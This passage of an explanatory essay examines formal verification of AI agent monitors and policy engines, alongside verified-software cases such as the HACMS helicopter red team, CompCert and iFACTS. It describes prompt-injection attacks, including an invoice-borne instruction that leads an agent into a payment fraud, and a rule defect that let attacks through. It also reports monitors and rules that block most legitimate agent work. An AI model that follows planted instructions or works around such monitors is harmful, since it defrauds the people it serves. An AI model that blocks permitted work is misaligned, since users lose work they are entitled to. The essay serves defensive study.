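A permission can also have a limit on its use, such as one email to each of two colleagues. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that revising such permissions can have surprising effects. Suppose the monitor searches a list from the top and uses the first permission that fits. The first permission on the list allows one email to Ben, and the second allows one email to Ana. If the agent writes to Ana and then to Ben, both emails go out.

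Now an administrator widens the first permission to cover either colleague. The email to Ana uses up that permission, and the remaining one covers only Ana, so the monitor refuses the email to Ben, even though it is legitimate. The agent could also email Ana twice, which the old list forbade. Comparing the single actions each list allows would reveal neither change.

Shivakumar and colleagues prove in Lean that certain revisions to a permission list preserve every sequence of actions the old list allowed. The method resembles the refinement proof for PocketFlow. Whenever the old list permits an action, the new list must permit it too, and the two sets of counters must stay matched. In a test with 51 revisions, the checks certified all 21 that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report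 from one to two preserves every workflow but also lets the agent send the report twice.

The monitor runs as compiled Lean code and decides whether to allow each call before the tool starts. Python code around it translates the policy, passes on the calls and reports the results. That code is unproved, and so are the descriptions of what each tool does. The proofs also assume that calls happen one at a time.

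The developers' example shows how an engine can enforce a rule that misses the owner's intention. The task was to send the public fields of a private report to Alice once. The first policy required public content, Alice's address and a single attempt, so it would have allowed any unrelated public text. A second version required the text to come from the tool that selects the public fields, but an attacker could satisfy this by passing other content through the same tool. A third version closed that gap by adding a rule about the tool's input, but the engine would have enforced all three versions correctly.

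### Rules extracted from a written policy

Most organisations write their policies in ordinary language. Yu and colleagues studied what goes wrong when a language model turns such a document into rules and a program enforces them literally. From two customer service policies in a public benchmark, a 26-billion-parameter model produced 79 candidate rules for an airline and 53 for a retailer. Many could not work:

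| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Customers must log in first, but the rule also blocks logging in | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands approval for reading | Checking a flight's status requires the customer's consent | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool lacks | A rule about insurance guards a tool with no insurance argument | 8 | 1 |
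| No tool can satisfy the rule | The rule demands a login where no login tool exists | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool | A rule about compensation applies to all actions | 11 | 2 |

A short program found these defects by comparing each rule with the tools' argument lists, without a prover or solver. It repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones. In a separate experiment without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked. A larger commercial model made the same kinds of mistakes.

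The checks show only that each rule can operate. They don't prove an invariant, and two rules that pass individually can still block each other. A rule that can operate may also be wrong. One telecom policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

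The argument check matters most for security. One rule blocked messages to an unknown `recipient`, but some email tools call that argument `recipients`. The rule found nothing to read, so it never blocked anything. This is the same failure as the vacuous document rule in the PocketFlow experiment, and here it let attacks through. Yu and colleagues measured how often a hidden instruction led to a successful attack in which a harmful call actually ran:

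| Type of work | Without the argument check | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Slack messaging | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Travel | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Office workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% |

Only the Slack row isolates the effect of the check. For travel and office work, the model extracted the rules again, so other differences between the two rule sets also affected the results.

Missing rules are harder to find than broken ones. To measure compliance, Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules by hand. With the extracted rules in force, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's state-changing actions and from 30.8% to 6.9% of the retail agent's. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 came from two clauses that the model had never turned into rules. FORGE, a related system described in the same paper, uses both people and automatic checks to compare the extracted rules with the source document.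 It records which events depended on which earlier ones and applies rules written in a logic language to that record.

The proof doesn't establish that the record is accurate. The program that enforces the extracted rules accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so a hijacked model can't authorize a payment just by claiming that the user approved it. But the program's banking rule allows payments to anyone in the account's history, and Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could become an approved recipient by sending the user a small payment.

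The evidence behind each claim therefore differs from system to system:

| System | Engine | Invariant | Owner's intent | Events and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tether* | Key properties proved | Proved for sequences of any length | Tested on benchmark tasks | Tested by random workflows and attacks |
| Agenra, by Shivakumar and colleagues | Core proved, Python code assumed | Preservation proved for some revisions; forbidden sequences searched for in a finite model | Assumed, with tests on examples | Assumed |
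| Cedar | Lean definition verified, Rust engine tested against it | Solver checks single actions | Left to the policy's author | Assumed |
| OpenShell's prover, by NVIDIA | Outside the prover's scope | Solver checks single actions | Left to the operator who sets the limit | Assumed |
| NOMOS, by Yu and colleagues | Tested | Not proved | Tested with replays and separate rules | Assumed |

### Legitimate work that the rules block

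The repair that stopped the Slack attacks also stopped most of the agent's useful work. The agent completed 90.5% of its legitimate Slack tasks without any rules, 57.1% with the faulty rules, and 14.3% with the repaired ones. The repaired rules allow channel messages and web requests only to targets that the user named. A request such as "summarise the article Bob posted" requires the agent to open a link it found by reading, and the rules block that link just as they block one planted by an attacker.

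Success fell less where users usually name the target. It dropped from 87.5% to 65.0% in office work, from 79.2% to 70.8% in banking and from 75.0% to 70.0% in travel, though the banking and travel samples were too small to confirm a real drop. Even in banking, the rules blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

Limits on repeated actions can also block legitimate retries. In one of the airline runs, a customer confirmed a booking, but the first attempt to make it failed because of a formatting error. The rules counted the confirmation as used and blocked the retry, and the agent passed the customer to a human. Shivakumar and colleagues' monitor also counts a failed email as sent, since the failed call may still have had an effect.

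*Tether* wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 legitimate runs, or 4.7%. In 50, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, which an owner might well want to block. In 17, the agent had run a command such as a search through every file, and the monitor treated the agent as having read the secret ones. The developers refined the policy using benchmark runs, so the rate could be higher on unfamiliar work.

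When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor wrongly stops few legitimate tasks. If one task in a thousand contains an attack, a monitor that catches every attack and wrongly stops 4.7% of legitimate tasks raises about 47 false alarms for each real attack. *Tether* suggests asking the user instead of refusing in some of these cases. But then the guarantee would depend on the user's answer, and Claude Code's users approved most requests.

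## Which harms can no proof about an agent's software rule out?

Suppose the office agent's policy engine is correct, its rules match what the company wants, and every label is accurate. The agent may email Ben in accounts, and it sends him one of these two messages:

> The supplier's account number is still 20417.

> The supplier's account number has changed to 88365.

Both are calls to `send_email` with the same recipient and subject and a short text. One text is true, and the other could cost the company a lot of money. Which one is true depends on where the supplier banks, and the policy engine has no record of that.

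A rule can use an action's name, its arguments and the recorded state to describe some harms, such as an email to a forbidden recipient or access to a path outside the folder. It can't describe harms that depend on what the action means, such as a false statement, a summary that leaves out a loss or a cruel email to a colleague, because these have the same form as permitted actions.

A better engine would not help with the second kind. Suppose the agent sends the same email in two worlds and the monitor holds the same records, but the email is true in one world and false in the other. The monitor has the same input in both worlds, so it makes the same decision and either allows the false email or blocks the true one.

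More information can help. Staff could confirm suppliers' account numbers by phone and keep them in a register, and the developer could add an action `notify_account(supplier)` that copies the number from the register into a fixed message. If the agent has no other way to mention account numbers, it can't send Ben a number that differs from the one in the register. However, the register becomes part of the trusted base, and the agent can no longer write to Ben in its own words.

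Moon and Varshney accept this limit for containment verification, which does not cover truthfulness or deception.

### A fraud made of permitted actions

The false email could be the last step of an attack that begins with a hidden instruction in an invoice:

| Step | Why the rules allow it |
|---|---|
| The agent reads invoice 318, which contains the instruction | The file is in the reports folder |
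| It searches the mailbox to see how the supplier usually writes | The search tool is on the list |
| It emails Ben that the supplier has a new account number | Ben is an approved recipient, and the email contains no secret data |
| Ben pays the invoice into the attacker's account | No rule applies, because Ben is not part of the agent |

Every proved rule holds throughout, and so does effect exclusivity, since the agent's only effect on the outside world was an email that passed through the verified loop. Ben sent the money himself after reading that email, and no proof about the software covers his actions.

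The company could try to block the fraud by labelling everything that outsiders wrote as Untrusted, tracking that label as *Tether* tracks secrets, and forbidding emails to accounts once the agent has read Untrusted text. This invariant is provable and would stop the attack. But suppliers are outsiders, so it would also prevent the agent from telling Ben about genuine invoices.

A proof can therefore prevent a harm that depends on meaning if the company forbids a wider class of actions that a rule can recognise. That may be acceptable for account numbers, but not for misleading summaries, because the rule would have to forbid all summaries.

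### Adding a model of the world

Some researchers want to extend proofs from an agent's actions to their consequences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

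For the office agent, the specification might be that no payment goes to an account the supplier doesn't own, and the world model would have to include Ben. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing things a person might do and requiring the verifier to check every one. If the list includes "Ben pays the account given in the email", the verifier rejects the fraudulent email. It also rejects a genuine notice of a new account unless the model contains independent evidence that the account number is right. The company therefore needs the register again, although this time it reached that conclusion by reasoning from the outcome.

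The guarantee also depends on how well the model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets the specification in the model for *n* steps, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

> (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With ε at one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a simpler backup system ready to take over. The formula doesn't determine ε, which people have to estimate from evidence.

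Writing the specification may be even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, so the rule requires a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. The rule could use a measurable substitute for harm, but a capable system that optimises against it may satisfy it while still causing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a rule against lying raises similar problems.

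### Missing models and missing data

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the models this plan needs do not exist and will not soon. He notes that engineers used a verification tool to check that bugs would not make the onboard software of the Perseverance rover fail, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely on Mars, as it did in 2021. To predict precisely how a new virus affects a person, he argues, one would have to simulate the body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the starting state of the body or brain in question. For misinformation, a chatbot's developer doesn't know whose mind to model, because anyone might pass the text on.

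Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). Her main answer is that a model can be vague and still true. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is useful if 50 degrees is safe, and it may not need complete data about the starting state. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't.

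Ammann applies this to viruses. One could check each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This check is a good answer to the claim that a proof needs a simulation of the whole body, though it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. She says that her wider plan for using such checks is beyond current capabilities. The check covers only entry into cells, while the example in the 2024 proposal also included protection against sequences that help to make toxic chemicals.

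The first of Hatfield-Dodds's two objections is that models are too large to verify. Ammann largely agrees but considers this beside the point, because her side wants to verify an AI's outputs against a world model rather than verify its weights. She is right, and the PocketFlow proof likewise holds for a model of any size.

His second objection is that reality is partly unknown. He mentions that scientists can't account for perhaps 40% of human RNA, so proving that a DNA sequence is safe for people would require an enormous advance in biology. He thinks a world model doesn't solve this problem, because someone must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort on listing the threats and examining them directly. His objection applies to any proof about physical or social outcomes. It shows that the hardest part of the work lies outside such proofs, not that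 they are impossible.

The proposers have two general replies. The first is that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and theirs at least requires writing them down for others to inspect. That is an advantage, though a written assumption about how Ben reads his email is no easier to test than an unwritten one. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be operating in a world that can be modelled accurately. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs a model that is accurate along only one successful route, while a verifier needs one that covers every route. The attacker's model may also be in a form that nobody can read.

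In a comment under Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds says that monitoring a running system would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. This objection fails, because a guarantee that depends on a model is a good reason to check that the model still fits. He also complains that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the plan is feasible, but AI in general when they argue that it is necessary. This is harder to answer, since Ammann herself says that her approach is a poor fit for chatbots and that specifying safety for natural language seems intractable. The same problem applies to the office agent's emails and summaries, which are in natural language.

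### Locks, lists and time limits

The two sides disagree less about narrow uses. Dalrymple and colleagues list several that need no elaborate model of the world: computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI hardware that works only in a permitted place or until a set date, and a remote off switch for that hardware. Each specification concerns something the device can check, such as whether a key matches or a date has passed. The proof still needs assumptions about clocks, location signals and physical tampering, but not a definition of harm. In the office agent, a proved login rule would keep strangers out, but it would not stop an employee with a valid password from asking for a misleading report.

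For DNA synthesis, much depends on which version of the proposal is meant. The 2024 paper mentions a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, and also an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a limit. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds attack the second, broader version. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, defends a narrow one in the comments under Ammann's reply, in which the machine makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Comparing a sequence with a list is a check on form, like comparing a recipient with a list of colleagues. The biologists on the board judge meaning before the machine runs. Omohundro also told Dickson that he agreed with most of his specific points but drew different conclusions from them.

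Ammann suggests another way to limit harm without interpreting text. An AI might hide a message or a trick in its choice among several correct answers. If a proof shows that an answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This could work for a well-defined calculation, such as the payroll total, but not for a summary, which has many acceptable wordings.

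The main public programme behind these ideas has also moved towards software. Safeguarded AI is run by ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that it would no longer concentrate on controlling physical systems, and his leading example of what to build was a formally verified firewall. Ammann now runs the programme, and by May 2026 its first focus was cybersecurity, as she explains in *Safeguarded AI*. She also considered it less likely that countries would agree in time to put powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers. The programme still aims to reach energy grids and medical devices later.

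### What the NIST theorem proves

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. This looked like a much more general limit. If it covered every kind of safeguard, it would seem to rule out the proofs about the office agent too.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He first assumes a system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some infinite set of prompts, and a checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. For a forbidden prompt *x* and a number *n*, consider this statement:

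> Every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.

There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could confirm it for one of them. A program could then search through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found a confirmed case, and output that prompt. The program consists of some fixed code and the number *n*, which takes up little space (a million fits in 20 bits). For a large enough *n*, the program is therefore shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that the checker confirmed no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so for such an *n* the checker can never confirm the statement, even where it is true. Vassilev gives a similar argument for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt.

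Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof. The truths that the checker can't confirm are about the lengths of programs, and a guard can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The theorem also applies to a guard that refuses every prompt, which is useless but can't be evaded. The search in the proof also runs through the forbidden prompts one by one, which presupposes some way of recognising them.

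The practical warning has better support from experience. Attackers disguise requests as poetry, role play or professional questions, and Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. A fixed filter that has to interpret language will probably miss an attack eventually. NIST recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

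Vassilev counts policy engines among the guardrails, but even his broad conclusion would not invalidate a proof of one narrow property. If a prompt completely takes over the office agent's model and makes it request an email to a stranger, the verified loop blocks the request, whatever the prompt was. The same prompt could still produce the false email to Ben. A narrow proof helps with the last of NIST's recommendations because it limits what a successful attack can do.

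Other impossibility results can be misread in the same way. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Engineers who verify a guard need a proof about only that one program, and if they can't find it, they can rewrite the guard more simply and try again. When an earlier paper argued from computability theory that nobody can contain a superintelligence, many popular summaries took it to mean that nobody can design a complex AI without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, pointed out that this reading would have huge implications for the well-established field of formal verification.

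## What has partial verification achieved in working systems?

In theory, a narrow proof can limit the damage from a successful attack. Engineers tested this on a working helicopter by giving professional attackers full control of one part of the software and challenging them to reach the rest. Compilers, driverless trains and air traffic control also depend on partly verified software.

### A helicopter with an untrusted camera

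Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a helicopter that can fly itself, though a safety pilot rides along on test flights. Its flight computer controls the aircraft, while a separate mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as a camera.

As part of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, DARPA, the US military's research agency, hired a "red team" of penetration testers to attack a helicopter. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team compromised the original software within an hour through configuration and memory errors in third-party components. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), an account by the developers of the seL4 kernel, says the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

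The original mission software was a single program of 87,000 lines running on Linux. Boeing's engineers rebuilt it in four steps:

1. They ran the old software inside a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, but it made the next step possible.
2. They split the software into several virtual machines and connected them only where necessary.
3. They rewrote the most critical parts as small programs that run directly on seL4, without Linux.
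4. They worked out what the whole arrangement guaranteed.

The finished helicopter contained software of very uneven quality:

| Part | Assurance |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel on the mission computer | Proof that the code meets its specification and keeps components apart |
| Ground communication, cryptography and mission manager | Written in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors, but without a full proof of correct behaviour |
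| Network code | Ordinary C, carefully written |
| Camera software | None: it ran on standard Linux, and the engineers expected it to have flaws |
| Operating system of the flight computer | No proof: it was VxWorks, a commercial product |

The tools could not verify all of the software, so the engineers decided what to leave out by asking what a failure could do. If the camera breaks, the mission loses its pictures, but the aircraft isn't endangered if the camera's software can't reach anything else. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a compromise its hardware required. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the verified kernel ran on the mission computer, which stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

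### How the kernel contains the camera

seL4 gives each program a set of capabilities, which are tokens that identify an object and state what the program may do with it. Its developers proved three properties that matter here:

- Authority confinement: no component ever gains more authority than the access policy allows.
- Integrity: no component can modify data unless the policy permits it.
- Confidentiality: no component can learn about another without permission.

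In the helicopter, the policy gave the camera's virtual machine a channel to the mission manager. Authority confinement prevents the camera from ever acquiring a channel that the policy doesn't allow. Integrity prevents it from changing the mission manager's memory, so it can only send the mission manager messages. An attacker who controls the camera can therefore send false data, which the mission manager checks, but can't send commands directly to the flight computer. This argument doesn't depend on how the Linux system inside the virtual machine behaves, just as the PocketFlow proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

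The argument also makes assumptions beyond those about hardware and start-up code that the seL4 developers list for the kernel. The confidentiality proof excludes timing channels, which leak information through the time an operation takes. In 2018, the proof that the system starts with the right capabilities covered a precise model of the start-up program but not its code. The proofs about automatically generated communication code covered only one type of connection. The last step, from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole helicopter, was an informal argument.

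DARPA's case study *HACMS* describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's partition. That is true only if all the assumptions behind the guarantee hold, and no proof covered all of them.

### Six weeks of attacks

The red team had much better access than most real attackers. It had the design documents, source code and compiled programs, and its members also attended design meetings, according to Fisher in *DARPA’s HACMS Program*. The team tested the vehicles at the start of the programme and after each of its three 18-month phases.

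The team had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The engineers then gave the team root access, meaning full administrative control, to the partition running the camera's Linux system. The team still could not get out of that partition or disrupt the helicopter. In February 2017, the engineers repeated the test in flight with people on board, using an infected USB device and malicious camera software that tried to change the route. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

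This is good evidence that the containment worked, especially because the attackers started from inside. Quanta Magazine (2016) went further and called key parts of the system "unhackable with existing technology". The red team's final report more cautiously described the vehicles as "resilient against most forms of attack" and recorded no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components that the team assessed. The result applies to a system that the engineers had improved after earlier rounds of testing.

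The test can't show how much of the improvement came from proofs, because the engineers had also divided the software into partitions, switched to a safer language and added new authentication. No published account describes an attack on a version with the same partitions but an unverified kernel. The original break-in used configuration and memory errors, so the other changes might have stopped it on their own. The kernel proof protects against flaws in the kernel, but the test doesn't measure how likely the red team was to find one in an unverified kernel.

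The designers also left radio jamming out of scope, and they treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, including one that would crash the aircraft. They had no straightforward defence against an attacker who took over an authorised user's identity.

In the office agent, a tool that converts spreadsheets is like the camera, because it needs few permissions and the developer can isolate it. The model is more like the operator on the ground, since the rest of the system exists to carry out its requests. A policy engine can restrict those requests, but it must allow the model many more kinds of request than a camera needs. HACMS is therefore stronger evidence that developers can isolate an agent's tools than that they can control a hijacked model with useful permissions.

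### A compiler that testers could not break

CompCert is a compiler for the C programming language. Most of it has a computer-checked proof that if a source program meets a specification, the compiled program does too. The proof applies only if the compiler finishes and the source program avoids undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array.

The proof covers the middle of the compiler, where the optimisations happen. In 2011, it did not cover some of the early steps that interpret the source text. It also left out the final steps, which print the instructions, translate them into machine code and link the pieces together.

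In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested this compiler and ten others. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs that each have only one correct result, then compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code.

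| Compiler | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| GCC | 79 |
| LLVM | 202 |
| CompCert | 6 that produced wrong code, all in the unproved front end; 2 from an incomplete description of a processor; a handful of crashes |

One of the six front-end bugs affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the result should be 1 (true), but CompCert's compiled code returned 0. Partly in response to such reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

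The two processor bugs were mistakes in a specification. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction the processor doesn't have. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected it.

By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert with Csmith. CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find a wrong-code bug.

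A comparison within CompCert is more informative about what the proof achieved than the bug totals for GCC and LLVM. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert's proved and unproved parts with the same tool, Csmith, and found wrong-code bugs only in the unproved parts. Csmith was designed to stress the middle of a compiler, which is where CompCert has its proof and where the other compilers had many bugs. The totals for GCC and LLVM are not a fair measure of the proof's effect. Yang and colleagues concentrated on those two compilers, partly because their developers fixed bugs quickly, which made further testing easier, and CompCert supports only a subset of C.

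Eleven years later, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examined the bugs found in CompCert since then. None was in the verified parts. Two were in the unverified front end, a few were subtle errors in the processor descriptions, and most were in the last part of the compiler, which expands and prints instructions.

These were ordinary programming mistakes. The compiler output one rarely used instruction with its arguments in the wrong order. A routine for copying memory sometimes mixed up two registers (the processor's small storage slots), which produced wrong code without warning on four types of processor. Monniaux and Boulmé blame tedious code, many special cases and a lack of systematic testing. They observe that academics often worry about other unproved parts, such as the tool that turns the proved definitions into a running program,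 but Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs there that affected CompCert.

They also found mistakes that had not yet done any harm. Some instructions overwrote a register that the specification listed as unchanged. This apparently never produced wrong code, because the compiler kept nothing important in that register. But if a developer had added an optimisation that used the register, the compiler would have produced wrong code even if the optimisation had been proved correct. A mistake at the boundary can therefore stay hidden until someone changes the verified part.

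The seL4 developers compile their verified kernel with GCC, an ordinary compiler, rather than with this verified one, and check GCC's output automatically. Gernot Heiser, the kernel's lead designer, argues against using the verified compiler because the kernel's proof and the compiler's proof use different logics, and the developers can't be certain that both make the same assumptions about the meaning of C.

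### Trains, aircraft and a nuclear reactor

The helicopter flew as a demonstration, but air traffic controllers in the UK have had a partly verified system called iFACTS in full operation since November 2011. iFACTS predicts flight paths up to 18 minutes ahead and warns of possible conflicts. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) reviews verified software in practical use, including iFACTS.

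iFACTS has about 250,000 lines of code, many more than seL4's 10,000. Its developers could verify so much because they concentrated on a modest property, that the program never fails through errors such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of an array. Their tools split this into about 153,000 small claims and proved almost 99% of them automatically. People analysed the rest. A program can have this property and still predict a flight path wrongly.

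According to a report that Huang and colleagues cite, UK airspace capacity rose by an average of 15% in 2012 after controllers began using iFACTS. The increase shows that the tool was useful, but we can't tell from it how many failures the proofs prevented, because there is no comparable record for an unverified version.

The control software for the driverless shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris is more specialised, but the proof about it is stronger. Its developers began with a mathematical model of the control logic, refined it in steps and generated 158,000 lines of code from it. One property is that a block of track counts as occupied if a train has cut the light beam at either end or if the block's own detector reports a train. The proof establishes that the software follows this rule, but it can't establish that the detectors work. People also had to check by hand that the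 model matched the original requirements, which were in ordinary language, and Huang and colleagues report that the checkers found some errors.

At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, analysts compared the code of the main protection system with its specification, which took 250 person-years according to Huang and colleagues. The analysts raised about 2,000 comments, 40% of which led to minor changes or checks. They found no major fault, so the work mainly gave people better grounds for trusting software that was already good.

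### What 32 deployed systems show

Huang and colleagues started with 65 candidates from the literature and a questionnaire, and kept 32 systems that were both formally verified and deployed. They could confirm that 21 were still active. Teams on 22 of the 32 relied on unverified elements, so partial verification is normal. Some other teams avoided this by leaving out features they could not verify.

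CoCon is a website for managing academic conferences. Its developers proved that the core program reveals papers and reviews only to the right people. But during the second conference that used it, someone discovered a bug in the unverified web interface that made privacy violations possible.

Verification had other drawbacks. Fourteen teams reported performance problems, and programs compiled with CompCert run 10 to 20% slower than those from an optimising version of GCC. Seven teams said their methods would be difficult for an average developer. But four teams measured lower development costs after they introduced formal verification. seL4 and its main proof cost about $362 per line of code, compared with a common estimate of $1,000 for conventional software built to a high security standard.

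These results probably make verification look better than it is. People tend to publish successes, and much of the information comes from the teams that built the systems. Many of the projects that Huang and colleagues first considered had ended at or soon after completion. Teams that have the resources for a proof may also be unusually careful in other ways, which would reduce bugs even without the proof. The 32 systems include no software for AI.

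ExpressOS is a mobile operating system whose designers examined 383 known vulnerabilities and concluded that it would prevent 364 of them, or 95%. This is closer to a comparison than most projects offer, but the designers assessed their own prototype, and the result doesn't separate the effect of its proofs from that of its changed architecture. Users did not adopt ExpressOS, mainly because it was incompatible with older software.

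The cases above show that proved components can work for years and that known bugs tend to lie outside the proof. Because none of them comes close to a controlled comparison, they don't show how many failures a team would prevent by spending its next month on a proof. A controlled comparison would need two teams with the same specification, the same budget and similar skills. One would spend part of its budget on proofs, and the other would spend that money on testing and review. Independent attackers would then examine both systems without knowing which was which.

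### Choosing a boundary

The teams drew their boundaries for different reasons:

| System | Main property proved | Left outside the proof | Reason for the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Bird | The kernel isolates components | Camera software, flight computer's operating system | Criticality, and hardware that required VxWorks |
| CompCert | Compilation preserves a program's meaning | Printing instructions, assembling, linking | Some steps are hard to express in the proof's model of memory |
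| iFACTS | The program has no run-time errors | Accuracy of the predictions, controllers' decisions | A modest property made a large program manageable |
| Paris shuttle | The code follows the model of the control logic | Detectors, match between model and written requirements | The method suits logic with discrete states |

A component is worth verifying if its failure could cause serious harm and the rest of the system can't bypass it. The helicopter's kernel met both conditions.

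Size also limits what engineers can prove about a component, but designers can change it. seL4 is small because its designers moved every service they could out of the kernel. When a component is too large for a full proof, engineers can prove a weaker property, as the iFACTS team did. The boundary between what is verified and what isn't can therefore separate properties as well as pieces of code.

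Verification tools also limit what can be verified. Huang and colleagues conclude that programs with complicated internals but simple inputs and outputs are the easiest to verify. An agent's policy engine is therefore a better candidate than the whole agent. The engine receives a typed action and returns a yes or no, while the agent constantly exchanges text with people and websites.

Teams also have to repeat proofs when software changes. The iFACTS tools could recheck a small change in seconds, but adding a major feature to seL4 would take an estimated 1.5 to 2 person-years. A component that changes every week is a poor choice for a proof that takes a lot of human work.

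These cases suggest that the office agent's policy engine and the code that holds the mail server's password should have a strong proof. The output parser deserves more attention than it received in the PocketFlow proof, which assumed that the parser worked. It has the same role as CompCert's unproved outer layers, where most of that compiler's bugs were, and it reads text that an attacker may have influenced. The HACMS researchers verified parsers for this reason, and DARPA attributes a significant fraction of successful attacks to faulty parsers.

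## Where are bugs found in partly verified systems?

CompCert's bugs were concentrated outside its proof, but a compiler runs in a simpler environment than a distributed system. It reads a file, writes another and stops. A distributed system runs on several servers that exchange messages over a network. The network can lose, delay or repeat messages, and any server can crash at any moment. The office agent is more like a distributed system than a compiler, because it also depends on messages from machines it doesn't control.

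Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three distributed systems with computer-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi each make a group of servers behave like one reliable server, using the protocols (rules for exchanging messages) MultiPaxos and Raft respectively. Chapar stores values under names and is meant to provide causal consistency, meaning anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. All three are research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

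The search took more than eight months. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, ran it on a network and a disk that misbehaved on purpose, and checked whether a bug in one system also existed in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code that handles messages | 5 | Crashes, stale or corrupted data, injected commands |
| Interface code that handles the disk | 3 | Lost data, servers that could not restart |
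| Interface code and limits on resources | 3 | Crashes when one server fell far behind |
| Specification | 2 | A wrong program could pass the check |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two let wrong programs pass, one stopped the prover from running |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang, which is serious because people use such systems to keep services running when servers crash. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols, which are hard to program, and found none.

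### Half a message, and a message that arrived twice

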